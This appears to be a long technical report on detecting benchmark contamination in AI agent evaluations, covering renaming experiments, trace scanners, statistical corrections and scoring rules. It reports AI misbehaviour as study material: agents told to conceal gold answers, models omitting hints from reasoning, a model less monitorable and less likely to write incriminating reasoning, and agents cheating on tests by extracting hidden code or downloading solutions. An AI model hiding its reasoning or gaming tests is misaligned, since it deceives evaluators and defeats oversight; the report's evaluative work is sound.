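An altered-value rerun changes a few facts in one task. Other studies rename things throughout a benchmark and compare average scores. A model that relies on memory should do worse with the new names, but so might a model that finds them confusing. Chen and colleagues could not rule out this second explanation in their experiment with Django's code.

Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, separated these effects using TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave so that a program can check the design for errors. The model's task is to write a specification from an English description. In 111 tasks, the researchers replaced every name the original developers had chosen with a random one, then used the checking program to confirm that each renamed specification still passed.

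Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 28.3% to 18.2% after renaming, but this is not strong evidence of memorisation because most of the drop came from the grading. In 78 of the tasks, the grader required names that the description never mentioned. One of these tasks originally needed a property called `TypeOK`, a common name that a model might choose anyway, but after renaming it needed `Octvcq`, which no model could have guessed. On these 78 tasks, the success rate fell from 11.3% to zero.

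The researchers then graded the same answers by how the specified system behaved, ignoring names, on the 90 tasks where this was possible. Opus 4.8 scored 38.4% with the original names and 35.3% with the new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from −0.9 to 7.3 points, so there may have been no drop. GPT-5 scored 10.9% on both versions.

To find out how much renaming hurts a model that has no memory of the task, Bisharat and colleagues needed models whose exposure they controlled. They trained one copy of a model on half of the tasks and a second copy on the other half, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. If c is the success rate with the original names and r is the rate with the new ones, the part of the drop that comes from memory is the average of

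(c − r) for the copy that saw the task − (c − r) for the copy that did not

They did this with two open models. Adding the memory effect to the drop on unseen tasks gives the total drop on seen ones:

| Model | Drop on unseen tasks | Drop on seen tasks | Difference due to memory (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.9 points | 8.2 points | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 points | 4.9 points | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

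More than half of Qwen's drop on the tasks it had seen would have happened without any memory of them. Memory was easier to detect in the probability each model assigned to the original specification. Training on a task raised this probability, and renaming removed only about half of the gain, so renaming does not erase everything a model remembers.

These were single answers rather than agent runs, and each copy had seen its tasks only three times in extra training. Training on much more data could leave stronger or weaker memories. But the grading problem could affect any agent benchmark whose tests depend on a particular name. An evaluator who renamed the `edit_only` parameter in the Django task's tests would have to state the new name in the issue, or agents that solved the problem would still fail.

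*SynthWorlds* (2025) applies renaming to knowledge about the world. It pairs a collection of documents and tasks about real people and places with a parallel collection about invented ones. The tasks include questions that require several linked facts and an agent task that requires moving between pages. Without the documents, a model should do no better than chance in the invented world, so the amount by which it scores higher in the real one measures what it already knows. That difference reflects ordinary knowledge as well as contamination.

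An agent may also be able to work out a correct value from the material in front of it. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) examines this in data cleaning, where a model repairs errors in a table. It transfers the same kinds of error to renamed entries and relates each repair score to the clues left in the table. For example, a model that has never seen the dataset can correct a misspelt town if another row spells it properly. A reviewer should look for such clues before attributing a correction to memory.

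### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

A comparison of tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff is fairer if the two groups are equally difficult. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover the findings of scientific papers, groups its tasks by difficulty before comparing dates. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of an agent's claims that are right with the share of the expected claims that the agent found.

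| Agent's model | Difficulty | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 64.6 | 42.1 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 28.7 | 33.7 |
| o4-mini | Hard | 12.2 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Scores are higher on the older tasks in three of the six rows and lower in the other three, and the researchers conclude that tasks from before the cutoff have no consistent advantage. With only 40 tasks spread across these groups, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. A model can also do worse on recent material simply because it knows less about the period, as Zhang and Stadie found with forecasting.

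*SWE-rebench* (2025) makes a similar comparison for coding agents, using automatically collected, dated tasks. It compares results on tasks from January 2025 with results on tasks from March and April, and marks models released after 1 March, which might have trained on some of the January tasks. It also compares results on the newest tasks with results on SWE-bench Verified, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the Verified tasks were hand-picked.

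A task's date is only a rough guide to whether its answer was in the training data. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine this for individual bug-fixing tasks. It does not rely on comparing a model's patch with the gold patch, because a model may work out a similar patch from the issue, or may have memorized the gold patch but write the fix differently.

The first test checks whether the model trained on the project at all. It gives the model the beginning of a piece of code and checks whether the model can supply a particular word that follows. The code must occur more than once in the project, because models remember repeated text better. The missing word must be rare in other projects and hard to predict from the lines before it. These two requirements for the word rule out most correct answers that come from convention or context. A reviewer can also use them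 to decide which names in a flagged edit deserve attention.

If a model that has not seen the project gets each word right with probability P₀, the chance of at least k correct answers in n attempts is

p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts from n. Wu and colleagues suggest a P₀ of 0.1 when they cannot measure it. Five correct answers in 20 would then have a probability of about 4%, and eight would have a probability of about 0.04%. The formula treats the attempts as independent, which is only approximately true of code from the same project.

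If the model seems to have trained on the project, Wu and colleagues check whether the fix was still in the code just before the model's training cutoff. When the code has changed too much to compare directly, they run the task's tests on the later version. They validated the method on three open models with known training data. It ranked a contaminated task above a clean one about nine times in ten and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean tasks.

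Wu and colleagues also removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a similar benchmark. On medium-difficulty tasks, the success rates of the ten leading systems fell by more than 20% of their original values. The researchers attribute the drop to contamination, but the remaining tasks may also be harder. Some have fixes that developers later replaced, possibly because the underlying problem was difficult. The method shows that a model probably had the fix in its training data, but a reviewer still needs the trace, or a rerun, to judge whether an agent used it.

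## What a clean trace cannot rule out

Most traces are never flagged, but some of these may not be honest passes, because an agent that already knows the answer can also produce a trace without unexplained values. The more often the check catches contaminated runs, the more reassurance a clean trace gives.

Let p be the chance, before anyone checks the trace, that the run is contaminated, and let s and c be the check's sensitivity and specificity. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the run is contaminated becomes

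p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c)

With p at 30% and c at 99%, a check that catches 90% of contaminated runs lowers the chance to 4%, while one that catches 20% lowers it only to 26%. The catch rate for memorised answers may be closer to 20% than GPT-5.4's overall sensitivity of 70% suggests.

Checking many traces only partly makes up for a check's low sensitivity. If a share p of the traces is contaminated and the check detects a contaminated trace with probability s (its sensitivity), the chance that it finds nothing in n traces is (1 − ps)ⁿ. This assumes that the traces are independent and that people weed out false flags. On this basis, Mohl and colleagues calculate that a scanner with a sensitivity of 50% must find nothing in about 120 traces before an evaluator can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% are contaminated. At a sensitivity of 10%, the same conclusion would take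 about 600 traces, more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If contamination leaves no sign in the traces, checking more of them cannot rule it out.

### How a contaminated run can look clean

An agent may know the answer and still take every step needed to find it. Suppose a model has memorised Lena's order number, but has also learned from many other examples that a service agent looks up the customer, then her orders, then the contents of the order. It makes all three look-ups, so a tool returns the order number before the agent uses it. An agent that had never seen the task would leave the same trace.

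Language models can also have an answer to a single question before their written reasoning indicates one. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested this in two models by predicting each model's final answer from its internal activity, and by interrupting the reasoning at various points to make the model answer at once. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, both methods were highly accurate from the start, well before the written reasoning indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. The paper attributes the difference to difficulty, but MMLU is also older and more widely copied, so the models could have memorized some of the early answers.

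*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B, on school mathematics problems. When the researchers stopped the models after each step and asked for the final answer, the models generally did not have it early on. Models therefore sometimes need the written steps to reach an answer and sometimes have the answer before writing them. An evaluator could similarly stop an agent before its first look-up and ask for the order number. A correct reply would show that the agent already knew the number, even if the trace of a full run gave no sign of it.

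An agent can also remember an approach instead of a value. According to OpenAI, models that had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training were more likely to solve them, because they had information that the task descriptions left out. Some of that information is a name, such as `edit_only`, which a program can search for. But Mohl and colleagues found that hidden tests also required changes to parts of the code that the issue never mentioned. An agent that remembers which parts to change can open the right file, read it and edit it as usual. Everything it types may follow from the files it has read, with only the decision to change that part of the code coming from memory.

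An agent can look something up without relying on the result. It might query Lena's order and then return item 7740916253 because it remembers the number. In the unaltered task, the memory and the query result agree, so the trace is the same either way. Rerunning the task with a different item number in the order could show which one the agent relied on, much as corrupting the calculator's results did in the arithmetic experiment.

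Some tasks, such as τ-bench's impossible ones, have no hidden fact to check for, and others have one that is too easy to guess. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent's program has to output a single digit, so an agent that doesn't know the answer has a 10% chance of guessing it. Mohl and colleagues found SWE-bench Verified issues that described the gold patch verbatim, including the files to change. An agent can reproduce such a patch from its prompt, so even a perfect match wouldn't be evidence that it had memorized the patch.

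Finally, the log may leave out the evidence. If it shortens tool results, an evaluator who assumes that a value appeared in the missing text will also accept memorised values. Summaries are worse, because they can omit the call that contained the value. Mohl and colleagues describe BenchGuard, an automated system for auditing benchmarks that can use agent traces. On ScienceAgentBench, adding full traces raised the share of known flaws that one model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On BIXBench, where only summaries were available, the benefit was inconsistent. Those flaws were of many kinds, but a search for premature values depends even more on a complete record.

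### Agents with the answer in their prompt

To find out what a contaminated trace looks like, researchers need runs in which the agent certainly had the answer. Mohl and colleagues created some while developing their scanners. They put the gold solution in the agent's system prompt, then removed the system messages from the traces they gave to the scanners. They used five versions:

| Benchmark and version | What the prompt told the agent to do |
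|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Not reveal that it knew the gold patch |
| CORE-Bench | Not reveal that it knew the answers, but use them to make sure its report was correct |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, "direct" | Not reveal that it knew the gold solution |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, "subtle" | Use the gold solution to finish in as few steps as possible |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, "announce" | Name the benchmark and state that it knew the answer, without explaining how, then finish in as few steps as possible |

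Every agent in these runs had the answer, but the traces rarely showed this clearly. Mohl and colleagues report that the models often made a genuine attempt to solve the task, and sometimes failed it with their own solution.

The scanners flagged almost all runs in which the agent had to reveal its access, as in the "announce" version. They also flagged almost all of the separate runs on SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench in which the prompt contained no answer but told the agent to start by searching for one online. Mohl and colleagues consider such cases much less realistic. Because the instructions make the agent leave evidence in the trace, a high flag rate shows only that the scanners can recognise an open admission or a forbidden search.

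A clean trace from these experiments is a harmless miss if the agent ignored the gold solution and passed unaided, because its score is then valid. Some runs failed, which suggests that agents sometimes ignored the solution, since copying it would normally have been enough to pass. When a run passed, however, the trace may not show whether the agent ignored the solution or used it without comment. Comparing pass rates with and without the injected solution would give a rough idea of how much it helped.

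The experiment is an imperfect model of training-time contamination. The agents had the complete answer available at every step, while a model may remember an answer only partly, incorrectly, or only when something in the task prompts it. Three of the five versions also told the agent not to reveal what it knew, which a cautious model could have taken as a reason not to use the answer at all. Ordinary contamination involves no such instruction, so a remembered name or comment might appear in the trace more often. The experiment shows that an agent can have the answer and leave a clean trace, but not how often this happens when the answer is in the model's memory.

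Leaks in the environment can also go unnoticed when an agent works in good faith. Mohl and colleagues noticed that scanners flagged more traces when an agent tried to get around the benchmark than when it attempted the task as intended. They suggest running agents designed to look for shortcuts, which could find a stray answer file that an ordinary agent would leave unopened. The nearest equivalent for memorised answers is a closed-book test, in which the evaluator asks the agent for the answer directly instead of waiting for the agent to use it.

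### What visible reasoning adds

An agent's reasoning can explain an action that would otherwise be ambiguous. For example, the GPT-5.2 reasoning that OpenAI published showed that the model had not chosen the name `edit_only` by luck. In the CORE-Bench run, GPT-5.4 took the graph's labels from the plotting script. It had first written that the task told it to run the scripts, and had then considered working only on the last step to get the labels. Without those sentences, a reviewer might have thought the agent had overlooked the instruction.

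Silence is much weaker evidence. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model acknowledges the hint when it explains its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares acknowledgements in models' reasoning with those in their final answers, and three models showed an especially large gap:

| Model | Acknowledged the hint in its reasoning | Acknowledged the hint in its answer |
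|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These rates are approximate because they come from keyword searches. Even so, the gap is large enough that logs containing the agent's messages but not its reasoning could omit nearly all the acknowledgements.

Even when a trace includes the model's reasoning, that reasoning may not show what influenced the answer. Across the study, a Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, meaning that it reflected the hint's influence. A second method, which combined text patterns with another language model, gave 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that invited the model to agree with someone. Reasoning was more often faithful for hints that involved breaking a rule than for hints that applied social pressure. A leaked answer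 key resembles a rule-breaking hint, so it may be one of the easier cases to detect.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions whether hints are a fair test of faithfulness. Its researchers told small and medium-sized models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, chosen at random from those the model had not picked. They then examined the cases in which the model switched to that answer. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that did not influence it. This is a reasonable objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it does little to reassure an evaluator, because an accurate explanation can still leave out the one fact that would reveal contamination.

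Hint experiments also place the information in the prompt, where the model can refer to it. A model that has memorised an order number may be unable to tell whether the number came from a benchmark file or was made up, so it could leave the source out of its reasoning without concealing anything. The hint results therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of memorised answers that trace checks would detect.

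Reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer reading its reasoning is less able to detect its behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports that it held across most output lengths.

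OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. The overview discusses sabotage and deliberate underperformance, not memorised benchmark answers, so it is not evidence that Astra hides contamination in ordinary runs. OpenAI still concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

The change also makes flag counts harder to compare between models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, which may well be right. But if a check relies partly on what models write about their own actions, a model that reveals less will receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. Using such a check to rank models by contamination could therefore favour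 those that reveal the least about their actions.

Some researchers expect the problem to grow. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers safety experts' reaction to Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other developers extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

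Evaluators should therefore save any available reasoning and follow up when an agent says it recognises a task, but they should not clear a run because the agent never says so. The main check should use the tool calls and their results, since an order number that the agent uses before it could have learned it during the run is evidence whether or not the agent comments on it.

### Short runs and close matches

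Memorized benchmark content can affect a run without producing an unexplained value. The agent may finish unusually quickly, explore few dead ends or submit a solution close to the gold one. These signs can help an evaluator decide which clean-looking traces to read, but each can have other causes.

A short run and a lack of dead ends are largely the same evidence, because an agent that makes no wrong turns usually needs fewer steps. Counting them separately would exaggerate the case for contamination. Skill also produces both signs. A skilled agent reads an error message correctly the first time, searches for the right function and opens only the files it needs. The experiment with disguised Django code suggested that familiarity with a project has a similar effect.

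A fixed limit, such as "flag any pass in under ten steps", would flag more runs as models improved. It is better to compare the same model's step counts on published and unpublished tasks. Suppose an agent typically takes 9 steps on a benchmark's published tasks and 10 on new, unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty. It is probably good at the work. If it takes 25 steps on the new tasks, memory becomes a more likely explanation for the 9-step runs, provided the new tasks really are comparable. Even then, the difference applies to the whole set of tasks and cannot show which passes came from memory.

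Close agreement with the gold solution can be stronger evidence of contamination, since skill helps an agent find a correct fix but not the original developer's exact wording. The strength of this evidence depends on how many arbitrary choices the solution contains. A one-line fix may have only one sensible form. A longer patch might involve ten choices, such as the names of variables, the order of two conditions and the wording of a comment. If an agent without access to the patch had an even chance of matching each choice independently, it would match all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. The true chance is higher, because an agent that follows the project's style will match several together.

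A match also does not show how the agent got the solution. In the django-16950 run, the agent copied the fix and its comments from the project's history. A mismatch does not show that the agent had no access to the solution, because some agents in the injected-answer experiment had the gold solution in their prompts and still submitted different solutions that failed.

### Why a missed case does not weaken a found one

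A strong finding is convincing even if the check misses most contaminated runs. Suppose only one in ten agents that have memorised an order number use it prematurely. A premature correct number is then a million times as likely from an agent that has memorised it as from one that guesses, compared with ten million times if every agent that had memorised it used it prematurely. The missed runs make the count of contaminated traces too low, but they do not provide an innocent explanation for a run the check catches.

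Benchmark designers can make misses less common by including more hidden facts. If each of k facts has an independent chance q of exposing a contaminated run, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 10%, one fact exposes 10% of contaminated runs, five expose 41%, and ten expose 65%. Adding facts would help less than this in practice, because an agent that makes every expected look-up may not reveal prior knowledge of any of them, however many there are. The facts should also be ones the agent needs at different points in the task, not ten fields that a single query returns.

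Changing the hidden facts for every evaluation, as in an altered-value rerun, catches some of the runs that extra facts would miss. A program could then search every trace for the published values, including traces in which the agent looked up a fact and ignored the result. An agent that remembered only which approach to take would still have an advantage, and removing that advantage would require new tasks.

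## Turning flags into a contamination rate and a corrected score

Reviewing flagged traces gives an evaluator a count of confirmed cases. To decide how far to trust a benchmark result, the evaluator also has to estimate what share of all runs were contaminated and what the agent would have scored without contamination.

### How many traces to review

If a share p of the traces is contaminated, reviewers with sensitivity s have a (1 − ps)ⁿ chance of finding nothing in n traces. Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of traces they need to rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence:

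n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. The figure of about 120 traces from Mohl and colleagues, for ruling out a rate of 5%, applies to a reader who misses half the contaminated ones. A reader who misses nothing needs only 59, while lower rates take many more:

| Rate to rule out | Reader misses nothing | Reader misses one in five | Reader misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
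| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

Mohl and colleagues give 99 and 199 traces for a rate of 2.5%, but the formula produces those numbers for a rate of 3%. For 2.5%, it produces 119 and 239.

The formula assumes that flags have been verified and that traces are independent. Mohl and colleagues expect the independence assumption to have only a modest effect in most cases. It matters more when an evaluator runs each task several times, because a model that has memorised a task has memorised it in every run. For example, if 120 traces come from running 30 tasks four times each, and there is a 5% chance that the model has memorised any given task, a reader who misses half the contaminated traces would find no contamination about 24% of the time. With 120 different tasks, the figure would be 5%. The evaluator should therefore count tasks as well as traces.

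If reviewers find contamination, they need enough traces to estimate how common it is. Mohl and colleagues suggest about 200, which gives a margin of error below 5 percentage points if the true rate is under 10%, and about 8 points if it is 40%. Measuring a scanner's sensitivity requires screening more traces because only contaminated ones count towards it. A margin of about 10 points requires roughly 100 confirmed cases. If one trace in ten is contaminated, reviewers have to screen about 1,000 to find that many.

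### Correcting the flag rate

A scanner's flag rate differs from the contamination rate because the scanner misses some contaminated traces and flags some clean ones. If its specificity is c, the share of traces that it flags is

f = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for p gives

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to correct for errors in medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich et al., 2026) explains its derivation and limits, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

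Mohl and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84 for GPT-5.4. If it scans 1,000 traces at those rates and flags 200, the estimated contamination rate is 0.04/0.54, or 7.4%. On this estimate, about 52 of the flags are correct and 148 are false.

The estimated contamination rate depends heavily on specificity. Moving specificity across the study's confidence interval, from 0.82 to 0.86, raises the estimate from 3.8% to 10.7%. Moving sensitivity across its much wider interval, from 0.58 to 0.84, lowers the estimate only from 9.5% to 5.9%. Specificity has the larger effect because most traces are clean, so a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to many traces.

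Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the estimate:

[f(1 − f)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/r] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of traces scanned, and m and r are the numbers of contaminated and clean traces used to measure the scanner's error rates. With the uncertainty in s and c taken from their published confidence intervals, the 95% interval for the example runs from about 1% to 13%. In an example from HIV testing, Edwards and colleagues corrected a positive rate of 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty came from measuring the specificity on only 32 people without HIV.

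The formula can also give impossible answers. With a specificity of 0.84, a flag rate below 16% produces a negative contamination rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction in a study of peer review, sets such estimates to zero. Such a zero may only mean that the scanner raises fewer false alarms on these traces than on the ones used to test it. To account for related observations, the same study calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs of review comments. An evaluator could similarly resample whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together.

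### Verifying flags by hand

If people read all 200 flagged traces and discard the false flags, the specificity no longer matters. The formula becomes

p = v / s

where v is the share of traces with a confirmed flag. With 52 confirmed flags in 1,000 traces, the estimate is again 7.4%, but the 95% interval narrows to about 5% to 10%. This assumes that the reviewers judge every flag correctly.

The number of verified flags still has to be corrected for missed cases. If the check catches only 20% of contaminated traces, as may happen with memorised answers, 52 confirmed flags imply a rate of 26%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) does a similar calculation for a judge that checks customer-service conversations for defects. If the judge reports a defect in one conversation in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The paper presents this only as an illustration, because it measured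 the judge's sensitivity on types of defect and not on individual turns.

### When the error rates do not carry over

All these corrections require error rates that apply to the traces being checked. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between the models being compared.

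Fiedler uses J = s + c − 1, the denominator of the correction, to measure a judge's quality. A judge no better than chance has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates, so the correction can add more error than it removes.

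The same problem could affect a comparison of contamination rates. Suppose two agents are each contaminated in 10% of their runs, but the second writes less about its actions, so the scanner's sensitivity is 0.70 for the first and 0.35 for the second. With a specificity of 0.84 for both, the scanner flags 21.4% and 17.9% of their traces. An evaluator who applied the first agent's error rates to both would estimate contamination at 10% and 3.5%. Checking a sample of traces from each agent by hand would reveal the difference in sensitivity.

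### Four ways to score the affected tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks and passes 120, and reviewers confirm that 30 of the passes were contaminated. The evaluator can treat those 30 in four ways:

| Treatment | Calculation | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as passes | 120/200 | 60% | How often the agent passed by any route |
| Count them as failures | 90/200 | 45% | How often it passed without confirmed contamination |
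| Drop them | 90/170 | 52.9% | Its pass rate on the remaining tasks |
| Rerun them in altered form, with 12 passes | 102/200 | 51% | An estimate of its pass rate without the known answers |

If the agent would have passed x of the 30 tasks unaided, its score without the confirmed contamination would be (90 + x)/200. Only the rerun measures x, and the other methods assume a value for it. Leaving the passes in place assumes x is 30, and counting them as failures assumes it is 0. Dropping the tasks assumes the agent would have done as well on them as on the other 170, which makes x about 16.

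Dropping the contaminated tasks therefore gives a misleading score when they are easier or harder than the rest. If they were easy and the agent would have passed 27 of them unaided, its score should be 58.5%, so the 52.9% we get by dropping them is too low. If they were hard and it would have passed only 3, 52.9% is too high and the score should be 46.5%.

Dropping only contaminated passes causes another bias. Suppose the answers to 50 of 200 tasks had leaked, and the agent passed 30 of those 50 and 90 of the other 150. It passed 60% of each group, so the leak may have made no difference. Dropping all 50 leaked tasks leaves the score at 60%, but dropping only the 30 passes lowers it to 52.9%. An evaluator who plans to drop tasks should check the failed runs for contamination too.

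When comparing several agents, the evaluator should also drop the same tasks for all of them. Otherwise the agents are scored on different tasks. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for all agents, two of them because their solutions were public.

A rerun usually gives the best estimate of ability, but the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. For 12 passes in 30, the 95% interval corresponds to a score of roughly 49% to 54%. Changing a task for the rerun can also make it easier or harder. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that repairing defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, although their ranking barely changed. Uncontaminated tasks altered in the same way can again serve as a control.

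The rerun should keep everything else the same, including the software around the model. In the same study, changing only that software lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Tasks that use the live web are harder to hold constant. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of BrowseComp's original answers had changed or become inaccessible by the time other researchers saved its pages for BrowseComp-Plus. An agent may therefore fail a rerun only because a page is gone.

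None of the four scores accounts for contamination that the reviewers missed. If they caught 70% of the contaminated passes, the 30 confirmed cases would imply about 13 more among the other 90 passes. Counting those as failures too would lower the strictest score from 45% to about 39%. The evaluator can report that figure but would not know which passes to rerun.

### A leaderboard's rule

Leaderboards have reason to count affected passes as failures, because doing so is quick and gives developers no benefit from a leaked answer. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* applies this rule to what it calls reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole instead of showing the ability the task tests. Most often, the agent has found a solution online. In several runs, the agent ForgeCode downloaded a solution and put it in its own instructions file, and the maintainers changed those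 scores to 0.

Developers must now submit the traces of all passing runs, and a judge agent checks them. Developers can challenge its findings. Checking only passes is enough for this rule, because a failed run already scores 0, but it would not be enough for dropping tasks.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers remove a whole submission if the developer changes the benchmark to help its agent or gives the agent information about particular tasks. They removed QuantFlow's submission because its agent, Pilot, included the test files for each task. QuantFlow said this was an accident, and the maintainers invited it to resubmit.

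### METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of rule can matter far more than it does in the 200-task example. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and calculated the result in three ways:

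| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite take 16 hours or more, so a few decisions about those tasks can change the estimate greatly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

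METR's definition of cheating is broader than contamination. It covers any case in which a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Some of METR's examples are also run-time contamination, as when the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Others need not involve an answer. The definition does not mention answers remembered from training, so the 11.3-hour figure is not a score corrected for memorisation.

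### What to disclose

METR's readers can see how much the result depends on the rule because METR published all three figures. A report on contamination should give readers enough information to repeat the check and apply a different rule:

- The logs of all runs, including failures, with the exact input to the model and the result of every tool call.
- The list of hidden facts, and the calls that can legitimately reveal each one.
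- The matching program or scanner prompt, the scanner model's version, and the check's sensitivity and specificity, with the number and type of traces used to measure them.
- The number of flags raised, reviewed, confirmed and left undecided, and the number of unflagged traces that people read.
- The rule for affected tasks, when the evaluator chose it, and the score before and after applying it.

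Publishing the logs and hidden facts risks putting the answers into training data. An evaluator who changes the hidden facts for each evaluation can publish the old values once they are no longer in use. Otherwise, an independent reviewer can inspect the full logs while the public report gives only the counts and error rates.

*RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, follows much of this practice. Its developers fixed their grading rubric before grading any of the runs they reported, and measured how well their automated auditor agreed with people. They also published each run's transcript and audit score, after removing file paths and identifiers from the transcripts. Anyone can therefore repeat the grading, even though running an agent again will not reproduce the same transcript.

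Benchmark papers often leave out even basic details of their runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined the papers and public code for eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents. They gave each benchmark 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five categories:

| Category | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
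| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agent software and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average of the benchmarks' overall scores | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent benchmarks reported the cost of running the models or identified the exact environment by a fingerprint of its contents. Several gave only a version label, which their maintainers could later attach to a different environment. A reader checking for contamination may therefore be unable to tell whether a stray answer file was present during the original runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the audit as a pilot. One person scored each paper once, and a second auditor might reasonably have changed several scores.

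The audit deliberately leaves out contamination, so a paper could get full marks without reporting whether anyone checked for it. The failure category, for example, covers why agents failed tasks, whereas a contamination check mainly examines how they passed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they recommend that the agent's software automatically record the details at the end of each run. The same record could include the location of the full log, any unexplained values and the outcome of reviewing those values.
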